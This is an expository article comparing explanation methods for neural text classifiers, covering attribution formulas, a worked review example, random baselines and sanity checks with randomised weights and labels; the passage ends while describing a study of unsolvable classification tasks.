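# Comparing explanation methods for text classifiers: test tasks, random baselines and what they show

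## Text classifiers, explanations and the methods compared

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify a product review as positive or negative, or the abstract of a scientific article as computer science, mathematics or physics. Many text classifiers are neural networks, which return a probability for each class. A person can learn almost nothing from reading a network's parameters about why it classified a particular review as positive. An explanation method takes the classifier and one input text and tries to explain that prediction, usually with a ranked list of the words or phrases that mattered most.

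Dozens of explanation methods exist, and they often disagree about the same text, so users need a way to choose among them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine methods by having people use the resulting explanations in three tasks. Two of the nine were baselines that picked text fragments at random. The paper defines an explanation as an ordered list of text fragments, either single words or short phrases. A fragment is evidence if it supports the predicted class and counter-evidence if it counts against that class. For example, if a classifier labels a review positive, "works perfectly" would normally be evidence and "broke" counter-evidence.

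All nine methods give local explanations, which each explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes the trained model as a whole. According to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the choice between them depends on the purpose. Someone looking for bias across a system may want a global explanation, while a rejected loan applicant wants to know about one decision.

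The ranked list usually comes from a number assigned to each word, called its attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describes attribution as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the features of the input. Sorting the words by attribution puts the evidence for the prediction at the top and the evidence against it at the bottom. The survey also warns against reading attributions as causes. Most methods compute them relative to a chosen point of comparison, and they support claims about cause and effect only under assumptions about how the data arose. Studies rarely state these assumptions.

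### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade people and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that much earlier work had conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility for its own sake as an ethical issue.

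An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. They conclude that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. They also advise against asking people how good an explanation is, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. These objections do not rule out every experiment with people. If participants have to predict the model's output from the explanation, researchers can check the answers against the model itself, and Jacovi and Goldberg list this procedure among the existing approaches to evaluating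 faithfulness.

What would count as faithful is harder to pin down, because no independent record of a network's reasoning exists. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions at work in the tests that researchers use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of such decisions should then be similar as well.
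- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

Nearly all word highlighting assumes that each word contributes to the prediction independently of the others. But a word's effect can depend on its context. For example, "not" has a different effect before "bad" than before "good". Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this independence assumption. They also expect every explanation simple enough to read to fail on some inputs, because it leaves information out. They therefore call for measuring degrees of faithfulness by task, model or region of the input space, rather than judging explanations as either faithful or unfaithful.

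### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the closest kind, which they call application-grounded, users do their real work with the help of the explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. The natural comparison is with explanations other people have written for the same purpose. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly test the system on its intended task.

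Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them simpler tasks. Lay people can replace specialists, so samples can be larger and cheaper. Doshi-Velez and Kim give example designs in which participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's three tasks are human-grounded.

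Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher chooses a formal property as a measure of quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or measure in question. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

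Doshi-Velez and Kim keep the word "proxy" for measures at this last level, but any simplified task is a proxy task if researchers take its score as a stand-in for how useful or accurate the explanation would be in real use. A crowd worker who guesses a review's class from three words performs a proxy task, and so does a program that deletes the three words and records the change in probability. In both cases, researchers need separate evidence to justify what they infer from the score. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as open problems which formal measures suit which applications and what a simplified task must preserve of the real one.

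### A convolutional network for text

Two of the nine methods make sense only in light of the network that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explained with them, a one-dimensional convolutional neural network (CNN). It replaces each word of the text with a vector of 200 numbers, the word's embedding, which comes from a ready-made collection. Then it applies filters. A filter is a learned pattern for a run of n consecutive words, an n-gram, and here n was 2, 3 or 4, with 50 filters for each length. Every filter slides along the text and computes a score at each position. The network keeps only the highest score that each filter finds, a step with the name max-pooling:

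$$v_k=\max_t\ \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_{t:t+n-1}+b_k\right)$$

In this formula $\mathbf{x}_{t:t+n-1}$ stands for the embeddings of the n words that start at position t, $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned parameters of filter k, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The 150 surviving values form a feature vector $\mathbf{v}$. Fully connected layers, written FC, turn it into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

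$$\mathbf{p}=\mathrm{softmax}(FC(\mathbf{v}))$$

Max-pooling makes such a network easier to explain, because each entry of $\mathbf{v}$ comes from one place in the text and can be traced to a single n-gram. Words outside all of the selected n-grams did not contribute to the result, although they might after a small edit elsewhere in the text.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) queries a classifier without using its internal workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method for any classifier.

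1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word in it. A zero will mean that the word is absent.
2. Make many damaged copies by removing words at random, sometimes few and sometimes many. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 samples per text.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original text.
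5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, with at most K words in it. The coefficient of a word is its attribution.

The fit minimises a weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on a damaged copy $z$, $z'$ is that copy written as a list of ones and zeros, $g$ is the linear model, and $D$ is a distance such as the cosine distance. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

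Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The training data support the explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Because LIME uses a linear model, its single-word weights cannot describe the classifier's behaviour well if that behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that one can at least measure how well the linear model fits the samples and report that figure with the explanation.

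Shapley values answer the same question with an older idea. They come from the theory of cooperative games, in which they divide a joint payoff among the players. In a text the words are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. Add the words one by one in some order, note how much the output changes when word i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. With N for the set of all M words and S for any subset of them without word i, this gives

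$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP methods on this formula. They observed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT all explain a prediction as a constant plus a sum of contributions from the features present. They showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the total equals the model's output, absent features receive nothing, and attributions are consistent. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution does not fall.

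A 30-word text has more than a billion subsets of words, so in practice Shapley values are approximated. Kernel SHAP does this with LIME's procedure but different weights. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the full text, whereas Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric and highest for copies that keep almost all of the words or almost none. The Shapley formula also needs an output for the case where only some of the words are present, which a classifier does not supply by itself. One can blank out the missing words, replace them with words from other texts, or average over the words that usually accompany the remaining ones, and the results differ. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

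### Working backwards through the network

Methods that use the network's internals usually need to run it far fewer times. The most direct one computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each word's embedding, which is how fast the score would change if the embedding changed slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that this measures how sensitive the score is to the word, not how much the word contributed to it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of the contribution.

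Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and shares it out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised it for images, and Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, worked it out for a text CNN much like the one above. The network first processes the text as usual. LRP then takes the score of the target class before the softmax, calls it relevance, and sends it back layer by layer. A neuron k with relevance $R_k$ passes it to the neurons below in proportion to what each of them contributed to its value:

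$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The contribution $z_{jk}$ is the value of neuron j times the weight of its connection to k, plus a share of the bias. Suppose a neuron has relevance 4 and two neurons below it contributed 3 and −1 to its value. LRP assigns them relevance 6 and −2, which again sum to 4. Such negative relevance becomes counter-evidence. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large, so the variant LRP-ε adds a small stabilising term to the denominator. Arras and colleagues set this term to 0.01, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the same variant.

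The max-pooling layer passes all of the relevance to the n-gram it selected. The convolutional layer then divides this relevance among the embedding values of the words in that n-gram. Summing over the dimensions of each embedding gives one number per word, as the appendix of *FIND* (2020), a paper on debugging text classifiers with human help, also describes. Apart from the small amounts that the stabiliser absorbs, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the numbers for the words add up to the class score.

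DeepLIFT was designed to address a defect in gradient methods, which can miss an input's influence where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network that computes $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method would assign x no influence, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Deleting inputs one at a time can fail for a similar reason. If a review contains two phrases that would each suffice for a confident "positive", removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

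Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, therefore ask how the output differs from the output on a neutral reference input. For text Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used all-zero embeddings. DeepLIFT runs the network on both inputs, records for each neuron the difference between its two values, and assigns contributions C that add up to the difference in output:

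$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t$$

DeepLIFT gives each step of the computation a multiplier, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input, and combines the multipliers by a chain rule much like the one for derivatives. In the tiny network, with 0 as reference, the multiplier is ½ and the input has changed by 2, so x receives a contribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The contributions depend heavily on the choice of reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and consider it preferable in some cases to use several references at once.

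Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference value fixed at zero. When the reference input is all-zero embeddings, the neurons' reference values differ from zero only because of the biases. As one would expect, the two methods return similar lists for the CNN.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also needs a reference input $x'$, and for text they too suggest zero embeddings. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the real input, computes the gradient at points along the way, and accumulates the results:

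$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral in integrated gradients well enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs on every input, because the networks compute those outputs differently. Integrated gradients cannot, since it depends only on the function the network computes.

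Methods with sound mathematical justifications can still give different answers. One example is the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it determines the result. Shapley values give each input half because raising only one of them from 0 leaves the result at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

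### Grad-CAM-Text and decision trees

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni added two methods of their own, both tied to the max-pooling CNN. Grad-CAM-Text adapts Grad-CAM, an image method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the class score responds to them. In the text version, the effect of filter k on class j is

$$E_{j,k}=\left|\max\left(\frac{\partial FC(\mathbf{v})_j}{\partial v_k},0\right)\right|\times v_k$$

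The derivative states how much the score of class j would rise if filter k fired slightly more strongly, and $v_k$ is how strongly it did fire. The maximum discards every filter that pushes the score down. Each word then collects the effects of all the filters whose winning n-gram $N_k$ contains it:

$$E_{j,w}=\sum_k E_{j,k}\cdot\mathbb{1}[w\in N_k]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Finally, the method ranks the winning n-grams by the sum of their words' effects and selects the highest-ranked ones that do not overlap. To find counter-evidence, one replaces the maximum in the first formula with a minimum, which leaves only the filters that lower the score.

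No word can have a negative effect in these sums, so a longer n-gram never scores below a shorter one inside it, and the method will tend to select four-word fragments. Evidence and counter-evidence come from separate sets of filters, so the same phrase can appear on both lists if some filters that select it raise the class score and others lower it.

The decision-tree method imitates the part of the network that comes after max-pooling. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Here, each question is whether some filter value $v_k$ exceeds a threshold. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained one tree per class on the CNN's own outputs, so each tree learned to predict the CNN's answers, including the wrong ones. For each filter, they also computed the class whose score correlates most strongly with it. To explain a prediction, one runs the text through the predicted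 class's tree. Wherever a filter value exceeds its threshold, the corresponding n-gram is listed as evidence if the filter's most correlated class is the predicted one, and as counter-evidence otherwise.

The trees are imperfect copies of the networks. For the well-trained review classifier, they matched the CNN with a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.85, and each needed more than 5,500 nodes. This score is the mean over classes of an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. For the classifier of scientific abstracts, trees of 325 to 565 nodes reached 0.89. An explanation from a tree is therefore at best faithful to the tree, and it does not describe the network where the two disagree.

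### Words or n-grams

In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, LIME selects single words, while Grad-CAM-Text and the trees select n-grams. LRP and DeepLIFT give each word a relevance score, and the study also included a second version of each that ranks every run of two, three or four words by the sum of its words' scores. Both versions use the same underlying attributions and differ only in how they display them.

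The difference in display can still matter a good deal to a reader, who learns almost nothing from the single word "not" in a list of evidence but can understand "not what I wanted" on its own. However, n-grams have fixed lengths that ignore syntax, so a fragment may start in one sentence and end in the next. An n-gram may also rank high because of one strong word, even if the words around it contribute little.

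### Attention, concepts and free text

Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each word's internal representation and uses the weights to form a summary of the text. The weights sum to one and require no extra computation, so they look like ready-made attributions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance and that very different weights could often yield an equivalent prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained text classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Bastings and Filippova give a structural reason, which is that each word's representation may already contain information from other words when attention is applied. They recommend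 gradients, LRP or word deletion to developers who want to know which input words mattered. They also report an argument for caution about the whole debate. Even random attention weights barely hurt a text classifier's performance, whereas making all the weights equal badly hurts machine translation, so findings about classification may not hold for tasks where attention matters more.

Concept explanations measure how much a prediction depended on an idea that people have a name for, such as complaints about delivery in a product review, rather than on particular words. In the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user collects examples with and without the concept. The method finds a direction inside the network that separates the two sets, then measures whether moving in that direction would raise the class score. One explanation can cover many wordings,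 but someone has to choose the concepts and find the examples. Sarpong and Commey treat concept methods as a complementary line of research outside attribution. Most tests of word highlighting do not apply directly to concept methods because these methods do not return a list of fragments from the text.

Free-text rationales are explanations written in ordinary sentences, such as "The review is negative because the handle broke within a week." Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a design in which a separate component learns to write these sentences from human explanations. This training rewards text that resembles what a person would say, so it favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. An extractive rationale is a piece of the input that one part of the model selects and another part must classify from alone. Bastings and Filippova note that this can guarantee a faithful explanation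 in the sense that the classifier received nothing else, but it does not explain why the first part selected those words.

### One review, nine explanations

An Amazon review in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study shows how much explanations from different methods can differ. The product seems to be kitchen tongs, since it has handles and silicone tips and is twelve inches long. The reviewer finds them acceptable but too big, uncomfortable to hold and too hard at the tips, and hopes the remarks will help other buyers. The CNN correctly predicted "positive", with a probability of 0.514 against 0.486 for "negative". These are the three highest-ranked fragments on each side, except for the decision tree, which found only one piece of evidence.

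| Method | Against "positive" | For "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | "not"; "else"; "someone" | "comfortably"; "wanted"; "helps" |
| LRP and DeepLIFT, words | a colon; "tips"; "open" | "are"; "not"; "6" |
| LRP and DeepLIFT, n-grams | ". The tips open"; ": These would"; "in my hand and" | "are hard, not"; "about 6" between"; "not what I wanted" |
| Grad-CAM-Text | "not what I wanted"; "not rubbery texture like"; "Hope this helps someone" | "comfortably in my hand"; "I wanted : These"; ". The tips open" |
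| Decision trees | "'d imagined ."; "are . I wanted"; "would be ok" | "imagined . The tips" |

LRP and DeepLIFT returned identical lists, which is consistent with their being related methods. Almost all the other results conflict. LIME ranks the word "not" as the strongest counter-evidence, while LRP ranks it as the second-strongest evidence. LRP counts the phrase "not what I wanted" as evidence for the positive class, but Grad-CAM-Text ranks it as the strongest counter-evidence. They also disagree on the fragment about the tips opening, which LRP counts as counter-evidence and Grad-CAM-Text counts as evidence. In the table, Grad-CAM-Text lists "Hope this helps someone" both as counter-evidence and as its fifth-ranked evidence, which its formula permits. All five of its evidence fragments are four tokens long.

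Readers will probably prefer LIME's list to LRP's because "comfortably" sounds positive and "are" does not, even though the review uses "comfortably" in a complaint that the handles did not fit comfortably. The CNN may well have treated the word as praise, as LIME's list suggests, since a filter that spans at most four words can easily miss an earlier negation. Or the list may merely match what people expect of the word. The list alone can't show which is true, so its plausibility doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model.

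Part of the conflict probably arises because the methods decompose different quantities. LIME models the probability of "positive", which depends on the difference between the two class scores. LRP divides up only the score for "positive", before the softmax, so a word that raises both scores equally receives relevance even though it doesn't change the probability. This difference cannot explain all of the conflict, because Grad-CAM-Text starts from the same score as LRP and still disagrees with it. The predicted probability was also close to 50%, and the methods might conflict less on a confident prediction.

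Explanation methods still often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to choices that users rarely see: what it means for a word to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from it, how to perturb the text, and what quantity to conserve when propagating back through the network. On this view, choosing between two conflicting explanations is usually a matter of which assumptions one prefers, not which explanation is correct. That seems right for methods that define importance differently, but a user with a particular purpose can still use test tasks to find out which definition serves it better.

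### Which classifiers people explain today

The networks in the early comparisons were small. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the CNN above, and according to Bastings and Filippova, the attention debate was mostly about recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and have a single attention mechanism. Today a text classifier is more often a transformer (a network built from many layers of attention) adapted to the task, or a large language model that receives the text and the list of possible classes in its prompt. Older and simpler classifiers remain in use, and Sarpong and Commey address both tree-based models and neural networks.

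Whether a method can be used on a new architecture depends on what it requires from the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP require only the output for each altered text, so they work even on a model behind a commercial interface, preferably one that returns a probability, though the class label alone will do. Integrated gradients requires the embeddings and gradients, so it cannot be used on closed models, but it is not tied to a particular architecture. LRP requires a redistribution rule for every type of layer, so new rules must be derived when the architecture changes. Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees depend on filters whose strongest response points to one n-gram. Transformers have no such filters, so both methods would need a substitute for that step.

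## Random baselines and other controls

An explanation method's score on a test task depends on the texts, the classifier and the scoring rule as well as on the explanations. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ranked the words of each text by attribution and deleted them from the top until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. With BERT, an early and widely used transformer, they had to delete 68% of the words in financial headlines and 28% of the words in short biographies when they ranked words by the size of the gradient. When they deleted words in random order, they had to delete 72% and 51%. About half of the 40-point difference between the two datasets therefore appears with random rankings too. The gradient ranking improved on chance by 4 percentage points on headlines and 23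 on biographies.

### Building a fair random explanation

The random order in that test is a random baseline, an explanation generated by chance and tested in the same way as the real ones. Zafar and colleagues produced it by giving each word a random attribution between 0 and 1. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used two random baselines, one that picked single words from the text and one that picked non-overlapping n-grams of two, three or four words.

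A study that tests both words and n-grams needs both baselines, because three n-grams show the reader more text than three words do. Suppose ten words in a 100-word review give away its sentiment, and they are scattered at random. The probability that three random words include at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdot\frac{88}{98}\approx 0.27$$

For three random fragments of three words each, the probability is about 0.63. If the only baseline were random single words, n-gram methods could score higher just because they show more text.

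The amount of text can differ even between two n-gram methods. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's decision trees returned an average of 2.00 n-grams per explanation for the reviews and 1.77 for the abstracts, although the study allowed three. Grad-CAM-Text tends to select four-word fragments, whereas random n-grams average three words if each length is equally likely. A stricter design would give each method its own baseline, matching the number and lengths of the fragments that method selected from the same text. The baseline should also be displayed in the same way as the method's explanations. Some participants told Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni that they marked down fragments with awkward boundaries, which random n-grams will often have.

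A single random explanation can also be lucky or unlucky. In an automatic test it costs little to repeat the whole test with R different sets of random explanations, for example 999. If b of these sets score at least as well as the method, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

estimates how likely random selection is to do as well as the method did. People cannot answer the same question 999 times, so in a human study it is more practical to draw fresh fragments for every text and compare the method with its baseline text by text.

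Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 100 texts per task and dataset. This made 900 questions for nine methods, so each random baseline had one draw per text. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, so an average over 100 texts has a standard error of at most 0.1. In the worst case, a gap of almost 0.3 between two methods could still be due to chance. The significance tests compared each method with the best one in the same condition. They therefore show where random fragments were statistically indistinguishable from the best method, but not whether a method in the middle of the ranking beat random fragments.

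### The score of a blind guess

One might hope to calculate the chance level instead of measuring it. Suppose a participant has to name a text's class and receives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With K equally common classes, a blind guess is right with probability 1/K, so its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot 1+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot(-1)=\frac{2-K}{K}$$

Random guessing scores 0 on average with two classes and −1/3 with three. With the 28 professions in Zafar and colleagues' biographies, it would score about −0.93. The same score can therefore represent different improvements over guessing. A score of 0.2 always means that 60% of the answers were right, but guessing gets 50% right with two classes and 33% with three.

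The chance level also depends on the answers participants can choose. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni halved the gain or loss for participants who said they were not confident, which raises the expected score of a blind guess among three classes from −1/3 to −1/6. In two of their three tasks, participants could state no preference and receive 0, so someone with no information could avoid a loss. If one class is more common than the others, a participant who knows this can score higher than the formula predicts by always choosing that class.

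Even with these corrections, the formula cannot replace a measured random baseline, because people who see random words are not guessing blindly. A few random words from a mathematics abstract may well include "theorem" or "manifold". When participants guessed the class of scientific abstracts from selected fragments, random words scored 0.07 and random n-grams 0.29, far above the −1/3 expected from blind guessing. LRP's single words scored 0.26, which is about 0.59 above blind guessing but only 0.19 above random words, and slightly below random n-grams.

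### Controls for other questions

A random baseline shows whether a method selects fragments better than chance. It cannot show, for example, whether people needed an explanation at all.

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random words or n-grams | Does the method select better than chance? |
| No explanation | Does the explanation help with the task? |
| Full text | How do people answer when they can read everything? |
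| Classifier with randomised weights | Does the explanation depend on the classifier's parameters? |
| Classifier trained on random labels | Does the explanation depend on how texts and classes are related? |
| Name of the predicted class | Does the explanation convey more than the prediction? |

In the no-explanation control, participants do the same task without the explanation. If the selected fragments are all they normally see, they can only guess. The control matters more when they have other information. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's task on uncertain predictions, participants saw the predicted class and the probabilities next to the fragments, and could have relied on the probabilities alone. All 900 questions per dataset included some kind of explanation, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the probabilities.

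Whether the full text sets an upper limit on what selected fragments can achieve depends on what counts as a right answer. In the guessing task, participants scored points for naming the class that the classifier had predicted, even if the prediction was wrong, and the classifier had misclassified half of the 100 texts. A reader who always identified the true class from the full text would agree with the classifier on 50 texts, disagree on 50, and score 0 on average. Good fragments can beat the full text in this task because they can show what misled the classifier.

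An explanation that only named the predicted class would get a perfect score in the same task without explaining how the classifier reached its prediction. Real explanations can also reveal the class. A free-text explanation may contain the word "negative", and a highlighting method could pick words people associate with the predicted class, whether or not the classifier relied on them. Researchers can check for this leakage by giving some participants only the class name. If these participants do as well as those who saw the explanations, the score is no evidence that the explanations convey anything beyond the class name.

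### Randomised weights and random labels

The checks with damaged models come from image classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) explained a trained network's classification of an image, replaced the network's weights with random ones, and generated the explanation for the same image again. In one experiment they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and in another they randomised one layer at a time. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned, so it is useless for finding errors in the network.

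Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heat maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without any training. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rankings by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs, which distinguish evidence from counter-evidence, were soon unrelated to the original ones.

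In their other check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If the explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't show how scans and diagnoses are related. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites the example of a handwritten zero, for which many methods produced sensible-looking explanations from a network that classified no better than chance.

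Sarpong and Commey consider passing both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method that returned fresh random numbers every time would pass both. A failure is also harder to interpret than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomised-weights check on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. This may be because a method has little else to highlight in an image with a single object, whatever the weights are.

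The check remains in use despite these problems. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove features, such as Shapley values, reliably pass it on tabular and image data. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used it as a complementary diagnostic while acknowledging its shortcomings. One LRP variant in that paper ranked pixels almost identically before and after randomisation, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

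*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares plausible explanations of random networks to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues for treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a measure of uncertainty, and testing it against an explicit alternative hypothesis about what the network computes.

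### The same checks on text

Results for images do not transfer directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the checks with a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. When they randomised its layers from the top down, the median cosine similarity between the new and original explanations from integrated gradients was close to zero after the first layer. They attribute the contrast with images to the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and a reference input. In an image, this makes the outline of the picture appear in the explanation even if the gradients are meaningless. In a text, one has to sum over the dimensions of each word's embedding to get one number per word, and positive and negative contributions largely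 cancel. BERT trained on random labels also gave visibly different explanations.

Zafar and colleagues reached a less reassuring result. They kept BERT and three similar transformers as they were and randomised only the layers on top that turn the transformer's output into a class. They then took the quarter of words with the highest attributions in each text and measured how far the lists from the trained and the untrained model overlapped. The measure was the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. For comparison, they also trained a second model from different random starting values. It agreed with the first on 88% to 98% of the predictions, depending on the dataset and transformer, so one would expect much more similar explanations from this pair. These are the average overlaps, in per cent, over four datasets and four transformers:

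| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Two random selections of a quarter of the words would overlap by about 14% on this measure. Kernel SHAP gave clearly different lists for the trained and untrained models, whereas the gradient methods gave similar lists for both.

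The two studies probably differ because they treated the sign of the attributions differently. Zafar and colleagues measured the length of each word's attribution vector, which is never negative, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept positive and negative contributions apart. Randomising the top layers may change whether a word counts for or against a prediction but still leave it among the words the output is most sensitive to. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in images, where rankings survived randomisation only if they were based on absolute values. Some overlap is also legitimate, because the trained and untrained models in Zafar and colleagues' test shared most of their layers.

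Zafar and colleagues also ran their deletion test on the untrained models. For BERT on film-review sentences, changing the untrained model's prediction took deleting 26% of the words in the order ranked by Kernel SHAP, compared with 49% in random order. For the trained model, the figures were 22% and 61%. They count the result on the untrained model as a failure and recommend comparing deletion scores with those of an untrained model. It may not be a failure of the method, because an untrained model still computes something from the text, and an accurate explanation of that computation should do better than random order. The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible from its training data.

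Like random words, a randomised model needs to be drawn several times. One of the 16 untrained models in the study apparently assigned every text to the same class. Deleting words almost never changed its prediction, so all methods, including the random one, scored close to 100%, and a researcher who had tried only that model would have learned nothing about the methods.

### Explanations of an unsolvable task

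In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) built tasks that no classifier can solve. They generated sequences of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and assigned each sequence to one of two classes at random. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with periods, and another contained only periods and commas. In the third, each sequence was a random ordering of distinct punctuation marks. Each dataset had 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing.

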